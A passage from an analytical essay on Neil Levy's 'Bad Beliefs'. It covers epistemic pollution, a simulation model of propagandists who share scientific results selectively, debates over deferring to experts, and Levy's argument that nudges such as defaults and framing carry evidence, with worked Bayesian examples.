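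Edward Krug, a soil scientist in Connecticut, argued that natural processes were the main cause of changes in soil acidity. Other scientists soon refuted him, showing that acid rain was having a much larger effect, but opponents of regulation kept promoting his work. It appeared in political magazines and on the television programme *60 Minutes*, and in 1990 National Public Radio told listeners that scientists considered the matter complicated. In the early 1990s Oreskes herself taught Krug's arguments to earth science students at Dartmouth College as one side of an unresolved debate.

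One anecdote cannot show how often well-informed people are misled. But Oreskes had the training to assess the research and later became a leading historian of such campaigns, so her mistake is hard to blame on ignorance or carelessness. She was trying to be fair to both sides of a debate that one side had already lost.

### How genuine studies can mislead

A propagandist doesn't need bad science. For this point, Levy relies on a model that Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall discuss in *The Misinformation Age* (2019) and set out in full with Justin Bruner in the 2018 paper.

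In the model, scientists compare an established treatment, which they know works half the time, with a new one that is slightly better, though they are unsure whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, those who favour the new treatment try it on a number of patients, and all the scientists then update their confidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Policy makers do no research. They start out sceptical and listen to some of the scientists, but they also hear from a propagandist. The propagandist reads every result and, without inventing or altering any data, passes on only the genuine results in which the new treatment did badly.

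An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the new treatment succeeds 60 per cent of the time and researchers have 500 patients to test it on. In a study of *n* patients, the chance of exactly *x* successes is

C(*n*, *x*) × 0.6^*x* × 0.4^(*n*−*x*),

where C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways of choosing *x* patients from *n*. Adding this up for every *x* below *n*/2 gives the chance of a misleading study, meaning one in which the treatment fails more often than it succeeds.

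| Patients in each study | Number of studies | Chance that a study misleads | Misleading studies to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | about 6% | 0.6 |
| 10 | 50 | about 17% | 8.3 |
| 1 | 500 | 40% | 200 |

If the researchers run ten studies of 50 patients each, the propagandist will probably have at most one misleading result to share, but if they run fifty studies of ten patients each, there will be about eight.

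Suppose a policy maker starts out 25 per cent confident (odds of 1 to 3) that the new treatment is better. She thinks its success rate is either 60 or 40 per cent, so each success she hears of multiplies her odds by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5. A study with four successes and six failures therefore divides her odds by 2.25. If she sees eight such studies and nothing else, her confidence falls to about 1 in 2,000. If she saw the results for all 500 patients, with roughly 300 successes, she would be practically certain that the new treatment is better.

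It helps her to hear directly from scientists, but perhaps not enough. A typical study, with six successes out of ten, cancels one misleading study. If she hears of five typical studies and the propagandist's eight, her confidence still falls from 25 per cent to about 3 per cent. She would need at least nine typical studies to end up more confident than she began.

Weatherall and colleagues ran up to a thousand simulations for each combination of settings. In many of them, the scientists agreed on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the falsehood. Policy makers did better when they listened to more scientists, when studies were larger, and when the new treatment was much better than the old one. They often did worse when there were more scientists but each policy maker still listened to the same number, because the extra research gave the propagandist more stray results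 to use. A long scientific debate could also help the propagandist.

In a second version, propagandists paid for their own studies and published only the ones that suited them. This also worked, and worked best when they split their patients into the smallest possible studies. But Weatherall and colleagues think sharing other people's findings is often the better strategy, because it costs less and nobody can dismiss the research as the industry's own. They also replaced the propagandist with a well-meaning journalist who reported one result for each side in every round. Policy makers who relied on this journalist still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than those who saw all the evidence or two results picked at random.

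The model's policy makers follow Bayes' rule, but they naively treat the propagandist's studies as if nobody had selected them. Someone who knew about the selection would give those eight studies very little weight. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policy makers could allow for filtered evidence, but warn that some sensible-looking ways of discounting unreliable sources lead to lasting polarisation. They also accept that a model cannot prove that selective sharing delayed action on smoking, and they rely on Oreskes and Conway's history for that claim.

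### Cassam and doing one's own research

The philosopher Quassim Cassam has more faith in individuals. According to Levy, Cassam's *Vices of the Mind* attributes belief in conspiracy theories partly to faults of intellectual character such as closed-mindedness. If that is right, open-minded and careful people should be better at seeing through these theories.

Cassam and Levy disagree most sharply about how people should respond to a dubious argument they cannot refute. The philosopher Saul Kripke once read part of an article defending astrology, could not refute its specific claims, and dismissed it anyway. Kripke thought a little dogmatism of this kind can protect knowledge. Cassam thinks it destroys knowledge, because knowing something requires a right to be confident of it, and people lose that right if they refuse to engage with the other side. In his view, they should look for the flaw,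 do their own research and consult experts on technical points.

Levy tried to imagine following this advice when he came across an advertisement for a book by Rex Fleming, who argues that carbon dioxide has no effect on global warming. Fleming has a doctorate in atmospheric science and has published in reputable journals. Levy had followed climate science for more than a decade, but he could hardly understand Fleming's argument about radiation, let alone rebut it. He reckoned he would need to start with school mathematics and then spend hundreds of hours on the technical literature. Most climate scientists specialise in something else and would leave the rebuttal to a colleague.

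History is also hard for ordinary readers to judge, even though historians write in ordinary language. In 2019 the writer Naomi Wolf published a book arguing that Victorian courts had become harsher towards gay men. She relied partly on trial records containing the words "death recorded", which she took to mean executions. Judges used the phrase for death sentences that nobody was going to carry out. The book grew out of an Oxford doctorate that experts had examined, and a prominent human rights lawyer had made the same mistake about the phrase. Levy concludes that ordinary readers have little hope of judging for themselves between David Irving, who denied the Holocaust, and Richard Evans, the historian who exposed Irving's distortions.

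Cassam agrees that nobody should have to learn engineering to answer conspiracy theories about the 9/11 attacks, but says people can work out which experts to believe. Levy thinks even this is too demanding. He suspects that most readers who side with Evans do so largely because Evans represents the consensus, even if they believe his arguments convinced them. Levy thinks they are right to defer to Evans, and that they should do so because of the consensus rather than because they have investigated Evans's record.

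Levy admits that deference has its own risks. Doctors long dismissed the correct theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. He also says that a consensus is reliable only after many disciplines have tested it over a long period, which was not yet possible early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Even then, he thinks, most people would probably have done better to defer than to make up their own minds.

Some evidence supports Cassam. Marco Meyer and Mark Alfano found that people who score highly for intellectual humility are less likely to accept conspiracy theories and fake news. Levy doubts that humility is the cause. He suspects that educated liberals can tell which answers score well on the questionnaire, and that the same people reject conspiracy theories for social reasons. His explanation is plausible, but he doesn't test it.

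Sullivan-Bissett (2022), in *Believing badly ain't so bad*, finds Levy's main thesis persuasive but wonders what could count against it. Levy tells well-educated readers that they get things right because they defer so well. If Cassam's supporters found someone who had reached the truth on her own while surrounded by poor sources, Levy might redescribe her as having deferred too. A claim that can explain every success this way needs independent support. The Fleming and Wolf cases provide some, because they show how much work independent checking would take.

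Levy advises people to defer to the proper authorities, but he also says that people cannot reliably recognise those authorities. In *The (higher-order) evidential significance of attention and trust*, Dutilh Novaes (2023) points out that a trustworthy source must be both competent and well-disposed towards the person relying on it, and that outsiders find both hard to judge. Levy thinks the people who do recognise reliable sources are mostly lucky, because their families and schools taught them to trust sources that happen to be reliable. He may well be right, but this gives no guidance to someone who was less lucky.

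In *Bad Beliefs: Automaticity, Arationality, and Intervention*, a reply to Levy, the philosopher Stephen Gadsby suggests that individuals can at least improve their own information environments. People's clicks, likes and shares affect what they see online, and Gadsby argues that many polluted environments are easy to recognise. This is a more modest task than Cassam's, because it means choosing sources in advance instead of investigating every claim. It would not have helped Oreskes, who heard about Krug from sources most people would gladly have chosen.

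### Whether distrust is rational

Pollution also affects people who never fall for a fake. When the public learned about the imitation journals, Elsevier's real journals and academic journals in general looked less trustworthy. Levy argues that this loss of trust is rational, because people who know that universities manipulate rankings and that companies hide unfavourable trials ought to trust universities and trials less.

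Levy cites a survey in which 58 per cent of Republicans, but only 19 per cent of Democrats, said that colleges and universities had a negative effect on the United States. More education does not seem to help, since better-educated Republicans are less likely than other Republicans to accept the consensus on climate change. He suggests that education gives people who already distrust scientists better arguments against them.

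The survey doesn't show how much of the distrust comes from pollution and how much from party politics. Knowing that some journals are fake is a good reason to trust an unfamiliar journal less, but a much weaker reason to reject a conclusion that thousands of scientists in different fields have reached over several decades.

Gadsby doubts that bad beliefs are mostly rational. People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, even when fact-checkers have labelled it disputed. In experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, people who were doing a second mental task were influenced by statements the experimenters had told them were false. In another study, researchers assigned people to prosecute or defend an imaginary man accused of embezzlement. Those preparing to defend him became more inclined to think him innocent, although they had seen no additional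 evidence. Gadsby calls such changes arational because the processes behind them do not respond to evidence.

Dutilh Novaes also argues that hearing the same claim from many independent sources is a reason to believe it, but that sources often copy one another and propagandists can repeat a claim as often as they like. She agrees that people take a claim's prominence as a sign of its truth, but denies that it is therefore rational to do so.

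In his *Response to commentators* (2023), Levy admits gaps in the book but maintains that bad beliefs are "very importantly rational". Both sides could be partly right. The laboratory effects are mostly small and don't show that climate denial comes mainly from arational processes. But if repetition can change people's minds even after a warning, some pollution bypasses reasoning, just as critics say nudges do.

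### Cleaning up

Levy compares epistemic pollution to the ordinary kind. Most people would be better off with less of it, but no individual can do much about it, and anyone who cleans up alone bears the cost while others carry on polluting. A scientist who refuses to exaggerate her findings, for example, may lose attention and grants to colleagues who do. Levy concludes that reducing pollution will almost certainly take some coercion by governments or other powerful institutions. He says that he is not the right person to design policy, but he makes several suggestions:

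- Scientists should jointly maintain a list of illegitimate journals, since publishers can put pressure on one librarian more easily than on a whole community. Universities should refuse to pay these journals' fees or give researchers credit for publishing in them.
- Researchers should register their hypotheses and methods before they begin, so that they can't quietly change them or drop unwelcome results. Journals should be more willing to publish failed attempts to repeat a finding.
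- Governments could make research funding conditional on responsible dealings with the media, and scientists could stop cooperating with sensational outlets.

He also mentions refusing some speakers a platform and using nudges to improve beliefs. He doesn't expect quick results, partly because people who distrust an institution will also distrust its reforms.

The simulations support some of these ideas. Weatherall and colleagues recommend funding a few large studies instead of many small ones, or having scientists pool small studies before publication, so that propagandists have fewer stray results to choose from. They also want scientists to get more credit for rigorous studies that find no effect.

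The main objection to Levy's programme is that powerful people benefit from pollution. Dutilh Novaes thinks Levy treats political conflicts as if they were mostly about evidence. Polluters spread false claims about whom to trust as well as about the facts, and they will resist any clean-up. Her example is Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which President Bolsonaro and his supporters campaigned against the country's reliable electronic voting system. The Supreme Court tried to counter the disinformation, which led to a bitter political fight. Dutilh Novaes credits the outcome to a balance of power between the branches of government that still worked well enough, rather than to better management of information.

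In a review of *Bad Beliefs*, Schliesser (2022) argues that concentrated interests will keep finding new ways to pollute for as long as they survive, so reformers have to tackle them before or during the clean-up. Schliesser also doubts that the environment was ever clean, since people in every society have had reasons to mislead one another, and asks who would be in charge of cleaning it. Even a sound consensus has to be organised, and in the IPCC's case governments elect the scientists who run the assessments and governments also help nominate the authors. A citizen who trusts the IPCC's reports is therefore also trusting governments to choose well.

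Levy does acknowledge that some people would prefer to go on polluting, which is partly why he thinks coercion is necessary. But he doesn't explain who would coerce a powerful industry, or how to stop a government from using the same powers to protect its own falsehoods. His proposals for journals and research methods are the most convincing, because scientists could carry out many of them without first winning a political battle. But these proposals would do little about a company that uses honest research selectively, and nothing about a president who attacks the voting system.

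### What pollution does to autonomy

Suppose Ruth ignores the figure on the form and, after careful checks, follows the advice of the comparison site. A fund manager paid for the site's "independent" badge. The fund manager was counting on Ruth to reason well, not bypassing her reasoning, since a careless visitor might not have noticed the badge.

Ruth's conduct is hard to fault by the standard of rational agency. She was free to choose any fund, and she wanted a secure retirement throughout. Yet the fund manager largely decided where her money went, and she had no way of finding out. To govern herself, she therefore needed good information as well as good reasoning.

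Thinking harder about the same information would not have protected Ruth. An employer who leaves the form alone so that she can make up her own mind may in practice be letting the fund manager decide.

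## How a nudge can carry higher-order evidence

Ruth depends on other people for nearly everything she knows about pensions, so it matters whether she can reasonably depend on the figure her employer printed on the form. Levy thinks she often can. On his account, people learn from a default what someone else has concluded, and that conclusion is evidence for them even if they don't know how that person reached it.

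### Splitting the bill

The simplest example is Christensen's restaurant bill, where one friend's $43 and another's $45 give both of them a reason to be less confident. Some invented figures show how much less confident the first friend should be. Suppose each friend gets a sum like this right 90 per cent of the time, they work independently, and there are ten equally likely wrong answers. When two friends disagree, there are three possibilities. Only the first is right (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09), only the second is right (also 0.09), or both are wrong in different ways (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009). The chance that the first friend is right is therefore 0.09 ÷ 0.189, or about 48 per cent. The same method covers other cases:

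| What the first friend learns | Chance that her answer is right |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the others' answers | 90% |
| One friend got the same answer | 99.9% |
| One friend got a different answer | 48% |
| One friend, who is right only 85% of the time, got a different answer | 58% |
| Three friends each got the same different answer | about 1 in 8,000 |

Levy makes all of these points without the arithmetic. If disagreement should lower a person's confidence in her sum, agreement should raise it, and raise it more when the sum is hard. The number of people matters too, because several people are much less likely than one to have made the same mistake. She might say that she, at least, knows she was sober and paying attention, but this becomes less convincing as more people at the table contradict her.

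The 85 per cent case bears on what philosophers call the problem of spinelessness. People disagree about almost everything, so if every disagreement ought to lower their confidence, they would have little right to be confident of anything. Some philosophers reply that only disagreement from a true peer counts, meaning someone with exactly the same evidence and abilities. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that hardly any real disagreement would then matter, and Levy agrees. If a friend who is slightly worse at sums gets a different answer, the first friend still has good reason to check hers. She can ignore him if he says that two and two make five, or if he can't do arithmetic. Experts can likewise ignore most laypeople. A climate scientist has no reason to doubt her models because Donald Trump calls global warming a hoax, or because millions of people agree with him.

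The result for three friends holds only if they worked independently. If two of them copied the third, their answers add nothing, and the chance that the first friend is right goes back to 48 per cent. In *Response to commentators*, Levy says that pure copying is very rare, because people consider whether a claim is plausible, and who made it, before they pass it on. That is easier to believe about a restaurant bill than about pension advice, since few of the people who repeat a recommended pension figure could tell if it was wrong.

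### From a default to a recommendation

Levy first applied this idea to nudges in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, and *Bad Beliefs* develops it. The argument has four steps:

1. To present an option in certain ways, such as making it the default, is to recommend it.
2. A recommendation is evidence that the option is worth choosing.
3. Someone who gives evidence the weight it deserves is reasoning.
4. So a nudge that changes a person's choice in this way does not bypass her reasoning.

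The second step is the easiest to defend. Critics often complain that nudges change people's choices without changing the options. Levy points out that nobody makes this complaint about ordinary advice. If a friend recommends restaurant A, her recommendation doesn't improve the food, and her listener would have gone to B if she had recommended it, but nobody concludes that he is irrational. Her advice is useful to him because he doesn't know how good the food is and she may. He will also weigh it against whatever else he knows, and will probably stay away if he has heard that the restaurant just failed a health inspection.

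Levy distinguishes this defence from a more familiar one, which he associates with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. On that view, a rule of thumb is "ecologically rational" if it reliably gives the right answer in the setting where people use it, however it does so. Levy objects that this could justify anything that happened to work. If a benevolent God made dice give good investment advice, investing by throwing dice would be ecologically rational. Levy makes the stronger claim that people who follow nudges are responding to evidence as evidence.

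The first step needs more support, so Levy points to ordinary habits of communication. News bulletins begin with the most important story, so people learn to treat whatever comes first as important. He also asks readers to imagine an employment contract that by default puts 98 per cent of a $60,000 salary into a retirement fund. They would think whoever drew it up was incompetent. People evidently expect a default to be a sensible choice for someone in their position.

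But prominence doesn't always amount to a recommendation. People also draw attention to things to criticise them or warn against them, as Catarina Dutilh Novaes points out in *The (higher-order) evidential significance of attention and trust*. Levy accepts the correction. It does little to weaken the argument about defaults, since an employer is unlikely to print 8 per cent in the box as a warning. It matters more for shop displays and news coverage, where people have to work out from the context whether something is being endorsed.

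The fourth step also requires that the recommendation be what changes the person's choice. If Ruth keeps the figure only out of inertia, any advice it carries has had no effect on her. The 98 per cent contract does not settle whether people keep defaults out of inertia or because they take the advice. A lazy employee would cross out that figure too, because living on the remaining 2 per cent would be far worse than the effort of changing it.

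### Experiments on defaults

In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (2006), McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein tested whether people treat defaults as advice. They ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, and looked at both the people who set defaults and the people who face them.

McKenzie and his colleagues found that people who were more willing to donate their own organs were also more likely to think that others should donate and that enrolment should be the default. So a choice of default reveals something about the person who makes it. Other participants learned which default a policy maker had chosen, either for organ donation or for a retirement plan, and inferred whether the policy maker favoured enrolment and thought that other people should enrol. The researchers concluded that defaults work partly because they reveal policy makers' attitudes.

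*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* reports a repeat of three of these experiments with 602 Americans, registered in advance, in which all three results replicated. The researchers also added a group for whom nobody had set a default, and these participants still drew conclusions about the policy maker's attitude. Ruth's employer therefore could not avoid sending a message just by leaving the box blank. Participants also saw having no default as closer to a default of not enrolling than to a default of enrolling, which suggests that people read less into an opt-in rule than into automatic enrolment.

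The experiments are good evidence for Levy's first step, but they show only that people infer what a policy maker wants. To get from "my employer wants me to save 8 per cent" to "8 per cent is a good figure for me", Ruth must also suppose that her employer is reasonably well informed and wishes her well. The word "partly" also leaves open the possibility that inertia explains some of the effect, and perhaps most of it.

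### Experiments on wording

A doctor can tell a patient that 20 per cent of people who have a treatment die within five years, or that 80 per cent survive. People are more likely to accept the treatment when they hear the survival rate. Psychologists have usually regarded this as clearly irrational, since each statement is true exactly when the other is.

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that this is the wrong test. Two descriptions are equivalent in the sense that matters only if the listener can infer nothing relevant to her choice from the fact that the speaker chose one and not the other. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, give a short proof that the choice of words can be evidence. Let C be some relevant fact, such as that the doctor thinks well of the treatment, and suppose that doctors are more likely to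 mention survival when C is true:

P("survive" | C) > P("survive" | not C).

If the doctor must use one description or the other, she is also less likely to mention death when C is true. Under Bayes' rule, hearing "survive" then raises the probability of C and hearing "die" lowers it, so

P(C | "survive") > P(C | "die").

A patient may reasonably draw different conclusions from "80 per cent survive" and "20 per cent die", even if the two statements are logically equivalent. Sher and McKenzie accept that anything that follows from one statement also follows from the other. But the patient also knows which statement the doctor made, and the fact that the doctor said "80 per cent survive" is not equivalent to the doctor's having said "20 per cent die".

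The proof assumes that speakers choose their words in this way. Levy cites a finding from the 2006 paper that people who think highly of a research team are more likely to describe it by its successes than by its failures. The choice of words may also convey what is normal. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss ground beef, which people rate more highly when a label calls it 75 per cent lean than when it calls it 25 per cent fat. A common explanation is that "lean" has more pleasant associations. Alternatively, shoppers may infer from "75 per cent lean" that beef is usually less lean, and sensibly take that into account.

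The alternative suits Levy much better, but it may not cover every case. In the best-known framing experiment, participants imagined a disease that was expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most chose the certain option. When other participants read that 400 people would die under the first programme, most preferred the gamble. Sher and McKenzie say it is less clear how far the wording conveys relevant information here. Levy's claim that changing the frame means changing the higher-order evidence is therefore better supported for beef and medical treatments than for gambles.

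In most of these experiments, wordings are assigned to participants at random, so the wording someone reads is no evidence of what the researchers think. The participants don't know this and interpret the wording as they would in a conversation, so they may be reasoning well from worthless evidence.

### Scans and ballots

Scott Aberegg, Edward Haponik and Peter Terry (2005) described a patient to a group of lung specialists and asked whether they would order a CT scan; 54 per cent said they would. Other specialists learned that the scan had already been ordered but not yet done, and only 29 per cent of them cancelled it. If the earlier order had made no difference, about 46 per cent would have cancelled.

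The researchers attribute the gap to bias because, in their view, clinical facts should determine whether a patient has a scan. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the clinical facts support. The specialists in the first group split almost evenly, so the case was evidently hard, and in hard cases people should give more weight to what other competent people think.

That is a good answer to the claim that the earlier order was irrelevant, but it does not show why the specialists let the order stand. They may have respected the other doctor's judgement, disliked overruling a colleague or preferred to do nothing, and any of these motives would produce fewer cancellations. Levy also treats the two doctors as peers, although the earlier order came from an emergency physician, who would normally know less about lungs than a lung specialist. By his own rule about expertise,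 the specialists should have given the order less weight than one from another specialist. Repeating the experiment with an order placed by clerical error would help to separate these explanations, because if specialists still let the scan go ahead, respect for a colleague's judgement could not be the reason.

Ballot order is a harder case for Levy. He relies on a study of statewide elections in California by Josh Pasek and colleagues (2014), which he takes to show that order affects only voters who have no real preference between the candidates or know little about them. Levy says that advice from a fairly reliable source would work the same way. People use such advice when they have little else to go on and ignore it when they have better information.

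The same pattern would appear if voters who didn't care marked the first name to save trouble. Levy admits he knows of no direct evidence that voters take the order as a recommendation, and he argues by analogy from defaults and framing. The analogy is weakest where officials draw the order by lot, because then nobody has recommended anyone. Levy says people can give testimony without meaning to, for example when they don't know someone is listening. But someone who overhears a conversation still learns what the speaker believes, whereas an order drawn by lot doesn't reflect anyone's beliefs. A voter who doesn't know about the lottery may reasonably respond to what looks like advice, but she is mistaken in thinking that anyone gave it.

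### Tired and distracted people

Defaults and similar influences have more effect on people under cognitive load, such as those who are tired, stressed or doing two things at once. Many writers take this as a sign that such influences exploit mental laziness. Cara Ansher and colleagues (2014) hold that a default both serves as a recommendation and takes advantage of nonrational dispositions. The reasoning is that if defaults worked only as evidence, rested people would respond to them as strongly as tired people do.

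Levy thinks this is a mistake. Everyone agrees that people should rely more on others who know more than they do, and a person under load is temporarily less of an expert. In the restaurant bill example, suppose that one friend has a headache that cuts her accuracy from 90 to 60 per cent, while the other is as reliable as before. If they disagree, the chance that she is right falls to about 13 per cent, compared with 48 per cent when she was well. She ought to defer more than usual, and it would be irrational not to.

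This means that stronger effects under cognitive load do not show that defaults work irrationally. But it does not favour Levy's explanation over the older one, since both predict that load makes defaults more powerful. Their predictions differ for defaults that deserve no trust. Suppose a tired person knows that a default figure came from a random number generator. She has no reason to rely on it more if she is deferring to a recommendation, but she might well leave it unchanged if she is avoiding effort. This test would be imperfect, since an exhausted person may forget where the figure came from.

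Levy claims only that most nudges work by recommending something, and some fit his account less well than defaults do. Save More Tomorrow, for example, asks employees to save part of their next pay rise. Asking them to save part of this month's pay would also recommend saving, so it is not obvious that the programme gets better results by giving stronger advice. Some towns have painted fake potholes on roads to slow traffic, and drivers who brake are responding to false evidence about the road. Levy takes no position on whether such tricks are acceptable, but he says that if they are wrong, it cannot be because they bypass reasoning, since "deliberately misleading evidence is still evidence". He is unsure whether priming, in which exposure to a word or image affects later behaviour, gives people evidence at all.

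### Honest and hostile designers

How much a person can learn from a default depends on who chose it. Suppose, to take another invented case, that an option has a 50 per cent chance of being right for the person filling in a form. An honest designer makes it the default 80 per cent of the time if it is right for her, and 30 per cent of the time if it is not, because honest designers make mistakes. If she sees that it is the default, Bayes' rule gives

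P(right | default) = (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 73 per cent.

If the option is not the default, the chance that it is right for her falls to 0.10 ÷ 0.45, or about 22 per cent.

A hostile designer, such as a firm that earns more when customers choose badly, reverses the two rates. It makes the option the default 30 per cent of the time if it is right for her and 80 per cent of the time if it is not. When she sees that the option is the default, the chance that it is right for her is only about 27 per cent. If half of all designers are hostile and she can't tell which kind she is dealing with, the option is the default 55 per cent of the time whether it is right for her or not. Seeing that it is the default then gives her no evidence about whether it is right for her, so the chance stays at 50 per cent.

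Now suppose that she assumes every designer is honest:

| Share of designers who are hostile | Actual chance that the default is right | What she believes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
| 10% | 68% | 73% |
| 25% | 61% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 73% |
| 75% | 39% | 73% |
| All | 27% | 73% |

She applies Bayes' rule correctly in every row, and her assumption may be reasonable if she has only dealt with honest designers. But her good reasoning doesn't make the default a better guide. Levy accepts this, and says the same is true of spoken advice, which salespeople often use to manipulate customers. Still, it limits what his argument can establish. If he is right, people who follow a nudge are usually reasoning, but the quality of their evidence depends on the designers.

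The example also shows that defaults lose their value when people cannot tell hostile designers from honest ones. If she knows that a designer is hostile, she can treat the default as a warning, and it is as informative as a default from a designer she knows to be honest. A traveller who knows that an airline always preselects its most expensive insurance learns from the ticked box which policy to look at sceptically. The fund manager who paid for an "independent" badge made it harder to tell honest sources from hostile ones, so epistemic pollution can spoil nudges as well as ordinary advice.

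### Whether this is really higher-order evidence

Levy uses the term "higher-order evidence" for what people learn from a nudge, but philosophers mostly use it more narrowly. Tal (2021) says the literature presents it as evidence about whether our beliefs are rational, or about what our evidence supports. For example, people get such evidence when they discover that they are very bad at judging probabilities, or that others disagree with their assessment of the evidence.

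*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* discusses a typical case of higher-order evidence. A cargo pilot receives a request to fly beyond her planned destination, and at first she thinks it 50 per cent likely that she has enough fuel. She studies her instruments and becomes confident that she does. Ground control then tells her that she has been short of oxygen, and that pilots in this state interpret such readings no better than chance. Many philosophers think that she should go back to 50 per cent. She has learned that she may have misjudged her evidence, but nothing new about the fuel.

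Unlike the pilot, Ruth has formed no judgement for the default to cast doubt on, and she may have no first-order evidence about contribution rates. Much of the literature concerns people who get evidence against a belief they already hold. *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check*, for instance, discusses what a diner, Andrea, should do when she has worked out that the bill is $45 and then receives misleading evidence that she has made a mistake. The usual intuition is that she would be wrong to keep believing her answer as before, and that others could reasonably trust her sums less if she did.

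Dutilh Novaes notes that Levy's use of "higher-order evidence" is unusual, but she defends it on two grounds. Philosophers have not agreed on a precise definition, so there is room for a new use. And if a friend's disagreement about the bill counts as higher-order evidence, the friend's agreement should count too.

Levy thinks this defence covers only some of his cases. Agreement can show someone that she has handled her evidence well, or that she has not missed any. But as he says in *Response to commentators*, people often take advice on matters about which they have no other evidence. Higher-order evidence has to be about some other evidence, and Levy says that in these cases it is about the adviser's. When he recommends a restaurant, his listener learns that Levy's evidence suggests it is good.

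On this answer, the 8 per cent default is higher-order evidence only if whoever chose it had some evidence about pensions. If a clerk typed the figure by accident, it reflects nobody's evidence. Ruth may still have good reason to take it for advice, but she would be mistaken.

Yan Chen and Alex Worsnip classify testimony differently. Dutilh Novaes reports that they count someone's statement that something is true as first-order evidence that it is true. She suggests that perhaps only the signs of a speaker's competence and reliability are higher-order evidence. On this view, the figure printed on the pension form would be first-order evidence about how much to save, and Ruth's knowledge of who chose the figure would be higher-order evidence about how far to trust it.

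The mathematics lends some support to this classification. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* considers an instrument that reports whether some claim is true and is right with probability *r* either way. For someone who starts with confidence *p* in the claim, a positive reading should change it to

*pr* ÷ [*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)].

If *r* is 0.5, this comes to *p*, so a reading no better than chance should leave her confidence where it was. The default set by a designer who is as likely to be hostile as honest has no effect for the same reason. This treatment works well for thermometers, other people's testimony and, on many views, eyesight. But the paper argues that it cannot explain the pilot's case if she has become unsure what it is rational for her to believe. Before take-off, she would have said that certain instrument readings show there is enough fuel, whatever might later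 happen to her brain. By that standard, she should ignore ground control and stay confident.

Ruth does not face this puzzle, because she can treat her employer as an instrument of uncertain reliability without asking whether she has reasoned well. This makes it easier to accept that a default is evidence, but harder to see why it should count as higher-order evidence in the pilot's sense. Levy's main argument holds either way, because people who respond appropriately to first-order or higher-order evidence are reasoning.

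The distinction affects what someone who has already thought about the question can learn from a default. If a friend adds up the same bill and gets a different answer, Andrea has a reason to suspect her own arithmetic, because both of them worked from the same figures. Suppose Tom had compared the interest on his loan with the likely return on a pension and decided to clear the loan first. His employer chose the default of 8 per cent for the whole staff without knowing about the loan. Tom might learn something from the default about what suits most employees, but it would give him very little reason to think he had made a mistake about his own finances.

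## Whether a nudge's effect matches the evidence it gives

If Tom took the 8 per cent default as advice, he gave it far more weight than it deserved. Cases like Tom's are a problem for Levy's account, because a nudge can give someone a reason and still influence him much more than the reason warrants.

Levy denies that this is typical. In a 2021 reply to the philosopher Thomas Grundmann, who thinks nudges bypass reasoning, he wrote that people usually respond to the reasons in nudges "in ways that reflect their reason-giving force". In *Nudging for judging that p*, Piedrahita and Vermaire (2025) quote this claim and doubt it, though they agree with Levy that nudges can work through the same mental processes as good reasoning. Grundmann had argued that people who judge how common something is by how easily they remember examples are not responding to evidence. Piedrahita and Vermaire reply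 that ease of memory is some evidence, because common things are usually easier to remember. But they think it is easy to have *some* reason for almost anything. They borrow Mark Schroeder's joke that people have a reason to eat their cars, because people need iron and cars contain plenty of it.

### The Normative View

Most definitions of a nudge refer to fast or effortless thinking. Piedrahita and Vermaire test this idea on beliefs with an example. Someone takes a new phone out of his pocket during a conversation, and his friend sees it and believes that he has a new phone. A definition based on speed would make showing her the phone a nudge, because she forms the belief quickly and effortlessly, even though seeing the phone gives her excellent evidence for it.

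Grundmann's definition also requires that a nudge leave the person's representation of the facts unchanged. That would exclude the phone, but Piedrahita and Vermaire think it would also exclude nearly everything else. In their other main case, a politician's team hires a well-liked actor to read the lines in a campaign advertisement, though an unknown volunteer could have read them. Viewers learn a new fact, that this actor appears in the advertisement. This fact is also weak evidence for the politician's message, since a trustworthy person was willing to read it. But the team hopes that viewers will be persuaded mostly by the actor's reassuring voice and their memories of the upright characters he has played.

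Piedrahita and Vermaire therefore define doxastic nudges by how an influence relates to reasons, and call this the Normative View. On this view, one party nudges another towards a belief, or towards doubt or a degree of confidence, if three conditions hold:

- The nudger makes the person more likely to have that attitude by changing something in her circumstances. The nudger need not intend this or mean well.
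- The person keeps rational control over the attitude. This excludes hypnosis, brainwashing and electrical pulses to the brain.
- The rational force of the change does not explain its effect. This excludes the phone, because seeing it fully justifies the friend's belief. It includes the actor, if he persuades viewers more than the bare news of his involvement should.

The last condition makes Levy's view false by definition, since an influence that worked purely by giving good reasons would not be a nudge. Piedrahita and Vermaire know this, and they accept that their category would be almost empty if people responded to such influences strictly in proportion to the reasons, though they think this unlikely. Levy could also accept their definition and say that most of what people call nudges are recommendations. So the two sides disagree about how often a default, a frame or a prominent display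 influences people more than the reason it provides justifies.

The size of a nudge's effect cannot settle whether it matches the evidence the nudge gives. Suppose a default is weak evidence, enough to take an undecided employee from 50 to 55 per cent confident that 8 per cent is better for her than 3. If she has no other reason to prefer either figure, she should choose 8. A hundred employees in her position could all do the same without any of them overreacting. Tom, however, would be about 90 per cent confident, if he thought about it, that he should clear his loan first. The same evidence would raise the chance that he is wrong from 10 to about 12 per cent, so he should still cross out the default figure. Identifying an overreaction therefore depends more on who follows the default, and what reasons they have against it, than on how many people follow it.

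Levy's account of ballot order fits this pattern, since the order mainly sways voters who have little other information. But to show that its effect is in proportion to the evidence it gives, he would need a study that compares it with open advice, and he doesn't cite one.

### Comparing defaults with open advice

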